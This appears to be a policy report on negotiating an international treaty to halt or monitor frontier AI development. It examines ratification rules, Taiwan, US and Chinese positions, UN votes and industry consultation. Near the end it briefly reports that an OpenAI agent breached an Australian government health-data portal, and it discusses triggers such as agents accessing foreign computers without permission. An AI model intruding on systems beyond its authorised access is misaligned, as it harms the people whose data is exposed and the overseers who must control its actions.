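Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped frontier development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody restrained the rest of the world, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. These rough figures from 2025 suggest that both countries must be in the agreement from the first day, while most other states could join later.

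| What the state has | Main examples | What it could do from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | United States, China | Keep training larger models |
| Large stocks of AI chips | United States, China | Use the chips for banned runs or rent them out |
| Chip designers | United States, and China to a lesser extent | Design faster chips |
| Chip factories | Taiwan, and China to a lesser extent | Make chips that appear in no register |
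| Memory factories | South Korea, United States | Supply memory for those chips |
| Lithography machines | Netherlands | Equip new chip factories |
| Money and sites for data centres | United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India | Host work that the parties have banned |

The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models in an Epoch AI database that Dror Poleg charted in August 2026. In March 2025 the United States hosted about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputers by performance and China about 15 per cent, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

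The remaining 10 per cent is still about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million. At the speed used earlier, a thousand H100s could reach the threshold for the MIRI draft's ban in a month.

The countries in the supply chain matter because they will make future chips. Besides TSMC, the key manufacturers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, which dominate memory chip production. The MIRI Technical Governance Team thinks that if China, the United States and their close allies all joined, it would be virtually impossible for an outside country to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. This claim depends on China joining. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Huawei's chips and advances by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC are making the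 country less dependent on Western suppliers.

Before ratifying an agreement, the Netherlands and South Korea could use export licences to do much of what it would require of them. The Dutch government already refuses to let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China.

Countries with money and electricity could host work that developers are no longer allowed to do at home. The United Arab Emirates has a framework with the United States for a five-gigawatt AI campus. If half of that power went to the chips, the campus could run about 3.5 million H100s, and 1 per cent of them could reach the banned amount of computation in under a day. In return, the Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Washington therefore already has a way to press the Emirates to join. Saudi Arabia and India are also expanding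 their computing capacity.

Researchers can move more easily than data centres. If even a few of the people who can advance frontier AI moved to a country outside the agreement, they could greatly help its AI programme. The MIRI draft's research ban would therefore apply to citizens of member states even when they are abroad. The draft also proposes paying former AI developers to do safer work, much as the International Science and Technology Center gave Soviet weapons scientists civilian projects in the 1990s.

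### Taiwan

Taiwan has the most important chip factories but cannot join most treaties, because China claims the island and few governments recognise it as a state. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty normally applies to a party's entire territory, so Beijing might argue that its ratification covered the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Taiwan would reject that argument, and Beijing does not control the factories.

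Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear safeguards in Taiwan. Taiwan has been outside the UN since 1971, but IAEA inspectors still check its nuclear sites under an agreement between the agency, Taiwan and the United States. Taiwan has also said it considers itself bound by the principles of the NPT.

That arrangement depended on American pressure as well as inspections. In 1988, after a Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected and revealed secret weapons work, the United States made Taiwan shut down a research reactor that could have supplied plutonium for a bomb. Taiwan relied on American protection and nuclear fuel, but the United States now also relies on Taiwan for AI chips.

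Taiwan would have good reason to refuse the MIRI draft as written, because inspection records from TSMC would go to Beijing as well as Washington. Taiwan might accept inspectors from third countries who reported only how many chips left each factory and where they went. The reports would still need enough detail to show China that the factories were not secretly supplying an American project.

The World Trade Organization is another model. Taiwan joined it in January 2002, three weeks after China, as a "separate customs territory". Beijing could tolerate this title because it did not call Taiwan a state.

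### How the United States and China give consent

An American president can ratify a treaty only after two thirds of the senators present approve it. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 by 74 votes to 26. Two years later only 48 senators voted for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

Presidents can join some international agreements without a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Congress can approve an agreement by simple majorities in both houses, as it did in 1972 for the SALT I limits on missile launchers. A president can also make some agreements alone, as Barack Obama did when he joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016. Donald Trump took the United States out, Joe Biden brought it back, and Trump took it out again.

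The US president, acting alone, might not be able to lawfully commit the country to an AI agreement. A 1961 statute requires a treaty or an act of Congress for any commitment that would limit American armaments in a militarily significant way. Nobody has settled whether a military data centre counts as an armament.

Senate approval would show broader support, but it would not stop a later president from withdrawing from the treaty. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Trump withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019, both without a vote in Congress. The domestic law that carries out a treaty is harder to undo, because only Congress can repeal it. Congress passed such a law for the chemical weapons treaty in 1998, more than a year after the Senate approved the treaty.

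An AI agreement would need a law of this kind to register privately owned chips and restrict research. If the government took over any of the chips, it would also have to compensate their owners under the Fifth Amendment. If Congress failed to pass the law, the United States could unintentionally break the treaty, and the Vienna Convention does not let a party use its own law as an excuse for doing so.

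The MIRI draft would face another problem in the Senate, because the US president's representative on the governing council could agree with China to change American obligations without another Senate vote.

In China the State Council, the country's cabinet, negotiates treaties. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify or abandon the important ones, and it is unlikely to refuse a treaty that the Communist Party leadership wants. China could therefore ratify quickly once its leaders decided to, but it could also leave quickly, and foreign governments would see little of the debate beforehand. Governments worried about this would get more reassurance from inspectors inside Chinese data centres than from how China ratified the treaty.

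The United States and China signed the nuclear test ban on the same day in 1996, and neither has ratified it. Many arms-control analysts think China is waiting for the United States to ratify first. Under an AI agreement, each could likewise wait for the other while its own developers continued their work. They could avoid this by depositing their ratifications together, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1970.

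### When the agreement would take effect

The agreement's rule for entry into force determines which states must ratify it before it takes effect. None of the fifteen articles that MIRI summarises sets such a rule. Under the Vienna Convention's default, a treaty takes effect once all the states that negotiated it have consented. This would work if the United States and China negotiated the text by themselves, but if 190 countries did, any one of them could prevent it from taking effect.

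Earlier treaties set their own conditions:

| Treaty | Ratifications needed | Opened for signature | Entered into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | United Kingdom, United States, Soviet Union and 40 others | July 1968 | March 1970 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any 65 states | January 1993 | April 1997 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 states, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | March 1998 | February 2005 |
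| Nuclear test ban | All 44 states on a list | September 1996 | Not in force |

The test ban's list names the 44 countries that took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors. It includes India, which had said before the text was final that it would not sign. In 2025, nine of the 44 ratifications were missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. Russia had withdrawn its ratification in 2023. A long list is risky because every state on it must ratify. If each state had an independent 90 per cent chance of ratifying, a treaty that named two states would have an 81 per cent chance of entering into force. The chance would fall to 53 per cent with six states and 1 per cent with 44.

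The Chemical Weapons Convention did not require any particular country to ratify it before it took effect, so it could have started without the United States and Russia, which held the largest stockpiles. That put pressure on the US Senate. The 65th ratification, in October 1996, fixed the starting date, and the United States stood to lose its say in setting up the inspectorate if it had not ratified by then. It ratified four days before the treaty took effect, and Russia followed in November 1997. A similar deadline might hurry a hesitant government into an AI agreement. But if the government still refused, the other parties would have to stop their own development while their main competitor continued.

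A treaty can also do some good before it enters into force. The organisation preparing for the nuclear test ban treaty runs about 300 monitoring stations, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, although it cannot yet carry out on-site inspections. States can agree to apply a treaty provisionally while they wait for ratifications. The 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade operated that way until the World Trade Organization replaced it. States could begin filing chip registers under an AI agreement on this basis, though a state can normally stop applying a treaty provisionally just by giving notice that it doesn't intend to join.

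### A rule based on computing power

Negotiators could adapt the Kyoto rule by counting computing power instead of emissions. The agreement would then take effect once states with a certain share of the world's capacity had ratified. If a state holds s per cent of the total and the rule requires T per cent, nobody can meet the rule without that state when:

100 − s < T

The Kyoto Protocol shows how this affects bargaining. The United States produced about 36 per cent of the emissions that counted and Russia about 17 per cent. The protocol could take effect without one of them, but not without both, so after President Bush rejected it in 2001, Russia could block it. Russia ratified in 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

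The United States has 75 per cent of AI computing power, so its consent would be necessary under any rule that required the ratifying countries to hold more than 25 per cent. China has 15 per cent, so its consent would be necessary only if the rule required more than 85 per cent. A Kyoto-style rule, requiring 55 countries that together hold 55 per cent of computing power, could therefore bring the agreement into force without China. The United States would meet the capacity requirement by itself, and any 54 other countries could bring the total to 55.

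The result also depends on what negotiators measure. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) counts the power capacity of data centres it identifies as AI-oriented. It puts the American share at 67 per cent in 2024 and projects 73 per cent for 2030, when China would have 2.5 gigawatts, or about 5 per cent. Some of the difference may come from Chinese sites that outsiders could not identify.

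| Share required | By performance, March 2025 | By identified power capacity, projected for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | United States needed, China not | United States needed, China not |
| 80% | United States needed, China not | United States needed, China not |
| 86% | Both needed | United States needed, China not |
| 96% | Both needed, plus most of the remaining capacity | Both needed, plus most of the remaining capacity |

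Shares can also change quickly. China's share of supercomputer performance rose from about 20 per cent in 2019 to about 40 per cent in early 2022 and then fell to 15 per cent, though *Trends in AI Supercomputers* warns that gaps in the data may explain the peak. With a 40 per cent share, China could have blocked any agreement that required the consent of states holding more than 60 per cent of performance. The Kyoto Protocol avoided this problem by using emissions from a fixed year.

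Negotiators would also have to decide which country to credit with each chip. Five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and some of it is outside the United States. A chip that an American company keeps in Malaysia could count towards either country's total. Location is the better test for this agreement, since the host country would have to let the inspectors in. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a database that estimates where chips are from customs and production records. The database could provide a starting figure, but governments might dispute an estimate that decided who held a veto.

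A rule like the NPT's would be simpler because nobody would have to agree on a percentage. It could require ratification by the United States, China and perhaps 20 other states. The text could not easily name Taiwan, but it could delay the limits until inspectors were working in TSMC's factories.

### Starting with two countries or with all of them

MIRI proposes that the United States and China negotiate first and that other countries join later. The other approach is to open the negotiations to every state from the start.

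Small groups of states can negotiate quickly. After years of wider talks, American, British and Soviet negotiators took less than two weeks in July 1963 to write a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere. More than 100 countries eventually joined, but France and China did not, and they continued atmospheric testing until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade of multilateral negotiation, but almost every country now belongs to it.

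If the United States and China began alone, about 190 countries would start outside the agreement. Under the MIRI draft, those countries would lose access to new AI chips and could face force if they tried to build superintelligence, even though they had not helped write the rules. A universal negotiation would give them a chance to change the rules. It would also let governments with no frontier developers delay a text that the United States and China were ready to accept, especially if the talks required consensus.

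The NPT combined the two approaches. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a committee of eighteen countries. States without nuclear weapons then pressed for changes, and the final text included a duty to negotiate on disarmament. Washington and Beijing could similarly settle the limits and inspections in an AI agreement before opening the draft to others. This would take longer than a deal between two countries, but more states would have a reason to join.

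The order in which countries join matters most for the powers of the governing council. Under the MIRI draft, the council may invite selected countries to its debates and share sensitive information with them, but they get no vote. A country that joined after the United States and China had agreed on this arrangement could change it only with the consent of both.

### Persuading the states outside

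A country that stayed out of an agreement could still benefit from it, because it would face less danger from AI without paying for inspections. Its companies might also undercut competitors that had to obey the limits. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects small countries to hesitate over the cost of monitoring in particular. It proposes that rich members pay part of that cost and give new members access to their computing clusters.

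The MIRI draft would bar sales to countries outside the agreement of any chip made with 28-nanometre or more advanced technology, unless the technical body authorises the sale. This covers the main processors in modern phones and laptops as well as AI chips. The body could allow such sales freely, but its power to refuse them would put pressure even on a country with no interest in AI.

The draft has looser rules for rented computing power. A company in an outside country could still use AI chips in a member's data centre, under the same monitoring as everyone else. This makes membership less attractive to a country that only wants to use AI, because its companies can rent chips while its government avoids inspections. Scher and colleagues mention banning such rentals if necessary, but researchers and hospitals in the country would then lose access because their government had not signed.

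The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer used pressure and money to gain members. Its members restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members, and in 1990 they created a fund to help developing countries switch to alternatives. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every UN member eventually followed. However, ozone-depleting chemicals had substitutes, and a government that wants its own frontier AI model may not accept rented access instead.

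Under the Vienna Convention, a state's consent to a treaty is void if others obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. The states that wrote the convention condemned economic coercion in a separate declaration but did not make it a ground for voiding a treaty. Using sanctions to press a state to join would therefore be legally safer than threatening air strikes. The MIRI draft blurs the distinction between economic pressure and force, since one advantage of membership is that a country can own AI chips under supervision without other states attacking the chips.

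States that stay outside an agreement can sometimes wait until the pressure on them ends. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to control sales of nuclear technology. India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and tested more weapons in 1998. In 2008 the group exempted India from its main restriction, with the support of the United States, which wanted India as a partner.

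## What each government has accepted and refused so far

The United States and China, the two countries an agreement most needs, have agreed to hold talks, warn each other of serious incidents and keep humans in control of some military uses of AI, but they have not agreed to limit its development. A monitoring agreement like MIRI's would require each party to limit training runs, register its AI chips, admit foreign inspectors and accept the decisions of an international body. No government has accepted any of these four duties. The table shows the closest each had come to doing so by the end of November 2026.

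| Government | Nearest it has come | Form |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Warning China of serious AI incidents | Summit outcome |
| China | Warning the United States, and backing UN rules in general terms | Summit outcome, speeches and UN votes |
| 20 countries and the President of the European Commission | Exploring a body that could verify standards | Political declaration |
| India | Supporting UN discussion of civilian AI | Vote on a draft resolution |
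| Russia | Supporting UN discussion of civilian AI | Draft resolution of its own |

### What the United States and China have agreed with each other

The United States and China held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023 in Woodside, California, where Xi Jinping appeared convinced that the two countries needed an emergency channel. Four people who attended the follow-up in Geneva in 2024 told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, said that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap. He and the other officials who discussed the talks on the record are American, so a Chinese account might differ.

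In Peru in November 2024, the United States and China agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but found it uninterested. Its attitude changed in spring 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's model Mythos to break into computer systems alarmed both governments. Before Trump's visit to China in May, officials quietly discussed reviving the idea of an emergency channel.

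Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents when they met in Washington in September. The White House fact sheet also announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November. Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. According to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), the Cold War hotline of 1963 did not have this problem because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like.

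Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other of incidents, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. He thought a likely trigger was an AI agent accessing computers in the other country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American agent copied files from a Chinese ministry but damaged nothing, Washington would have to notify Beijing under Triolo's trigger but perhaps not under Chan's.

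Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda for the next round on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also mentioned the alert channel and warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. Nothing on this agenda would limit training runs or send inspectors into data centres, but a shared view of how to test models would still help anyone who later had to write a licensing agreement.

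Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, where China hosted the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit on 18 and 19 November. The unwritten understanding on human involvement in military decisions comes from this meeting, and the public knows of it only through what Bessent told CNBC on 20 November. Its scope is uncertain because he said both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A drone that chose a single truck to destroy would break the first rule but might not break the second.

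The dispute that derailed the Geneva talks continues. On 16 November, two days before the APEC summit opened, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said the two leaders' military understanding had nothing to do with this competition. That may be true of a promise to keep a person in charge of a weapon, but a chip register could hardly be kept separate, because it would show Washington how well its export controls were working.

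Reuters expected Trump and Xi to meet for a fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### The United States

The United States' objection to international control has hardened. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI by consensus, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. When the panel's 40 members came up for approval in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote and registered its "strong objection". The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States, as Shorouk News reported in *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا*. US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor. The panel can only assess evidence, yet the United States calls it an overreach of the UN's mandate, so the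 US government would presumably object far more to a body with inspectors.

In September the American representative told the Security Council that the United States opposed global governance of AI and the shifting of responsibility to international organisations, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". In Shenzhen he called AI "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements", and said "we have to watch it", VOA reported. These positions are compatible if the United States does the monitoring. An incident channel is also compatible with both, because it leaves every decision about American models to the US government.

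The administration has also ruled out licensing at home. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. Developers may refuse, and the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licence or permit (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). The order does not state what officials should test for during the 30 days. A separate government centre has agreements with five leading developers to evaluate their models before deployment, so the United States already has some of the expertise that licensing would need. To join a licensing agreement, it would have to make those evaluations compulsory and be able to block the release of a model that fails.

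Access for foreigners is more sensitive. For a time the US administration stopped American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for safety tests. It lifted the block in October, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Under the MIRI draft, Chinese inspectors would see American training code and data. The administration is a long way from accepting that, given that it hesitated to let even Britain, its closest intelligence partner, test finished models.

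The United States has been more willing to cooperate on supply chains. It leads Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories that aims to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI and rare earths. The members include the Netherlands, and Taiwan has endorsed the group's principles in a separate statement. In July the State Department offered funding for a platform to record the origin of chips and other goods and speed them through customs, starting with a pilot in Panama. Customs officers could one day use these records to help fill a chip register. For now, though, the group's purpose is closer to promoting AI than limiting it, since the United States and 34 other countries marked its June summit with a joint statement in favour of AI growth.

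Some Americans who follow the talks doubt that much more is possible. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the modest September results might be close to the most that relations with China allow. China is near enough to the lead to think it can catch up, which makes it harder for either side to stop. In keeping with this view, Bessent said in November that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

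### China

China has supported nearly every UN initiative on AI that the United States has resisted. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI cooperation, which 140 countries supported, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026). China also voted for the scientific panel. At the Security Council in September, the Chinese delegation called for restrictions on AI and close cooperation on safety. Xi said during his Washington visit that China and the United States had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

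None of this obliges China to do anything about its own models. The 2024 General Assembly resolution is non-binding, and it asks other countries to help developing nations get access to AI. The Tribune concluded that Beijing was content to hold the high ground in speeches "while conceding nothing on capability". At the Security Council, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, accused certain major powers of trying to keep their technological superiority through monopoly and "digital hegemony".

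China is also building its own institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026. Chinese officials describe it as a place for countries to cooperate more closely on innovation, with a tentative headquarters in Shanghai. A Chinese government research academy also invited organisations around the world to pool their methods for evaluating models, which would help a testing regime. But an organisation that promotes AI would need a different mandate, and probably different members, before it could inspect data centres.

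Beijing's reluctance to discuss limits is a little odd if it is truthful about its priorities. Chinese policy steers computing power towards applications in manufacturing, robotics and other industries, while the leading American companies are racing to build AGI. With those priorities, a ban on very large training runs would restrict China less than the United States, and inspections would let China prove that it had no hidden project. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told the Los Angeles Times that people in the field wonder whether the focus on applications is a "fake out". Most insiders the newspaper consulted thought it was sincere.

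Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that China has chosen to be behind. He noted that leaders of top Chinese laboratories openly complain of too little computing power, and some have said they may never catch up. If he is right, China has reason to be wary of a cap, because it might preserve the American lead and inspectors would see exactly how large that lead was. Negotiators could test both accounts by offering China relief from some export controls in return for access to its data centres. In November, Washington moved in the opposite direction.

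### The European Union and the Call for Control

The governments that have come closest to endorsing a monitoring agreement are mostly middle-sized. Finland's President Alexander Stubb and Norway's Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026, with demands for three groups:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
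- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and see that all regions have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore an institution able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The Finnish president's official page listed 22 signatories at the launch. They came from Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland (two), Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, plus Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. The list included no one from France, Britain, India, Japan, China or the United States.

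The signatures of the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates matter most for an agreement on chips, because the Netherlands is home to ASML and the United Arab Emirates could host very large data centres. Both have now endorsed the idea of verification, which neither the United States nor China has done.

They have not agreed to be verified, however. The Call asks states to explore an institution but does not specify what it would check, at what threshold, or what would happen after it convened the states. The Call also does not ask developers to slow down, as The Straits Times noted in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. A government could support all of it while its companies trained ever larger models, as long as someone tested them. The Call is therefore a better basis for a licensing agreement than for MIRI's halt.

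The initiative continued with an online meeting in late October, attended by leaders from 31 countries. Støre reported a consensus that governments could not ignore the warnings. Experts from interested states are to study how to make AI safer and discuss possible international mechanisms, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*. There are no reports that anyone at the meeting offered to open a site to inspectors.

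The European Union already regulates the largest models through its AI Act, so it would have to change its domestic law less than the United States would. It is less clear whether the EU wants an international agreement as well. Less than three weeks after Commission President von der Leyen signed the Call, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI. The Act can govern models that companies offer in Europe, but it does not let the EU send inspectors to Texas or Shenzhen. If Virkkunen meant that Europe needs nothing more, she disagreed with the declaration von der Leyen had signed.

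France has preferred to have companies and governments sign the same text. On 9 November it issued the "Paris call for AI safety and security" with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Several developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, also signed, promising to allow some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong. The text thus contains more demands on companies than on states. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign. Libnanews's *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable and no sanctions.

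Britain took part in that meeting remotely, though BetaKit does not list it among the signatories. Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the AI Security Institute's expertise, and he plans to make AI a top priority of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Three days later, Britain and Norway issued a statement of intent to share methods of testing advanced models and to make international rules work together better (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*). Japan's Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi also favours exchanges on risk assessment, but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. States that monitor models differently can still exchange test methods, but they could not share a common inspection system, because each would want to know that the others had been checked as thoroughly as it had.

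### India

India has avoided committing to any camp. It did not sign the Call for Control, and it has stayed out of China's new organisation because the two countries distrust each other. It belongs to Pax Silica, yet it voted with China and Russia at the UN in November.

According to The Tribune, India has consistently held that governance must not be used to freeze the gap in capabilities. The MIRI draft would freeze it in at least one respect, because an Indian company could not train a model the size of GPT-4, while American and Chinese companies could keep using theirs. Fair access to those models might answer part of India's objection, but it would not satisfy a government that wants to build its own. India's record with the nuclear treaty suggests that it can hold out for a long time.

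A licence system would suit India better because it sets no upper limit on size, but India would still have to let outsiders judge whether its models were safe. The Tribune advises India to help define "incident" and "capability threshold" now, before the United States and China settle the terms without it.

### Russia and the November vote

Russia supports a role for the UN in AI, but not in its military uses, which Russia's draft resolution explicitly excludes. The draft, presented with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, backs the UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It also opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies and calls for wider access for developing nations, Sputnik reported in *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026).

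The General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved the draft in late November by 79 votes to 57. The UN's press release listed 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), while Russian officials counted 42. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December, since committee approval is not the final step.

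The United States complained that the text favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the text departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said their objections were mainly procedural. Mexico voted in favour but asked the Assembly to respect the mandates it had already given the panel and the dialogue.

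Governments split over who should steer the UN's work on AI and how widely the technology should be shared. Nothing reported from the draft limits training or provides for inspections, so the 79 votes for it and the 57 against it don't show which governments support a monitoring agreement. Norway, which helped to launch the Call for Control, voted against the draft, while China, India and Brazil voted for it.

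Russia's other votes are better evidence of what it would refuse. In 2024 another committee voted 165 to 2, with Russia and North Korea against, for a resolution that only encouraged states to address the risks of military AI through voluntary cooperation, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. Russia's UN ambassador has said he sees no reason for additional limits on military AI, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The MIRI draft covers military data centres that exceed its size limit, so Russia would have to give up this position or obtain an exemption. An exemption would give every other party a place to hide a banned training run. Russia has few of the world's AI chips, but as a permanent member of the Security Council it could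 veto UN sanctions against a state that broke the agreement.

### The states outside the US-China talks

Many governments fear that the United States and China will write the rules for everyone. According to the Tribune's commentary, the middle powers want an institution open to all, while the United States and China have built a private channel that excludes the UN's other 191 members. The danger is that definitions the two countries agree on for a hotline will later become the basis of a treaty that other states had no part in writing.

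The case for the bilateral talks is that the two countries have about 90 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing performance. They are also rivals who distrust each other, and adding 191 delegations would not make it easier for them to exchange sensitive information. That reasoning seems right for a channel meant to stop one of them mistaking an accident for an attack. It applies less well to a limit on training, which would bind every country that joined and decide which of them could ever build a frontier model.

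Even the hotline leaves out countries that might need it. VOA reported that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data. Under the September arrangement, the United States would warn China about a comparable intrusion into a Chinese system, if the two ever agree on a threshold, but it would have no obligation to warn Australia.

Universal forums also exclude some countries, though less openly. When the Second Committee voted on Russia's draft, Cuba said that developing countries needed a meaningful role in setting the rules. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured funding for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the next session of the UN's dialogue.

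## Consulting AI developers and chip makers

An AI treaty would bind governments, but companies would have to carry out much of it. They own most of the chips, employ the engineers who know how training runs work, and would have inspectors in their buildings. Governments do not legally need the companies' consent, because they can bind them through national law. For example, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with American export controls.

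Negotiators who ignore AI developers and chip makers may write rules that nobody can apply, but those who rely on these companies too much risk regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the industry they were meant to control.

### Where companies know most, and where they have most to lose

| Clause | What companies know | What they may want |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | How fast chips run in practice, and how often honest re-runs give different results | A method that undercounts their computing |
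| Confidentiality | Which code, data and designs would help a competitor | Secrecy that also covers embarrassing evidence |
| Inspection access | Which checks would interrupt a service | Short visits with long notice |
| Thresholds | What models of a given size can do | A limit above their own next model |
| Exemptions | Which useful work the limits would stop | Room for ordinary product development |
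| Penalties | What a shutdown would cost them | Fines smaller than the gain from cheating |

Negotiators need help from AI developers and chip makers on measurement, confidentiality and access. Thresholds, exemptions and penalties determine how much business these companies lose, so governments should hear the companies' evidence on those terms but not negotiate them with the companies.

If a company can keep the gain from a banned training run even when caught, a fine deters the run only if it exceeds that gain divided by the chance of detection. For a run that would gain the company $5 billion and has a 50 per cent chance of being detected, the fine must exceed $10 billion. The EU's AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the cap is $1.5 billion,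 which would not deter this run even if detection were certain.

Technical advice can be self-serving too. Only the operators know how often a re-run fails to match the original computation when nobody has cheated. If they exaggerated this rate, negotiators might allow larger mismatches to avoid false alarms, which would make real violations easier to hide.

Chip makers' technical objections can be hard to separate from their commercial interests. In August 2025 Nvidia publicly rejected kill switches and back doors in its chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them. The security risk is real, but Nvidia also sells to foreign customers who might not want a chip that the US government can turn off.

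### The chemical industry and the 1989 Canberra conference

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best precedent for industry helping to write an arms-control treaty. In the 1980s the negotiators were stuck on how to distinguish weapons-relevant chemicals from those in legitimate use and how to make verification workable, according to Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40*. Thiodiglycol, for instance, is used to make both ink and mustard gas.

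To break the impasse, Australia's foreign minister, Gareth Evans, brought governments and chemical companies together in Canberra in September 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* reports that representatives of 95 per cent of the world's chemical producers pledged to support a ban on chemical weapons. The large producers had previously disagreed about inspections, which would intrude on private industry more than ever before. Tom Reynolds, the chief Australian industry delegate, said the global industry had never made a joint statement until then. IDSA (2012), an Indian defence research institute, considers the support of industry and civil society critical to many countries' ratification.

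Governments also ran trial inspections at working chemical plants in their own countries. Inspectors toured each plant, compared its production records with a practice declaration and took samples, while the operators watched for anything that might expose a trade secret. Negotiators in Geneva could then argue about what had happened in these trials.

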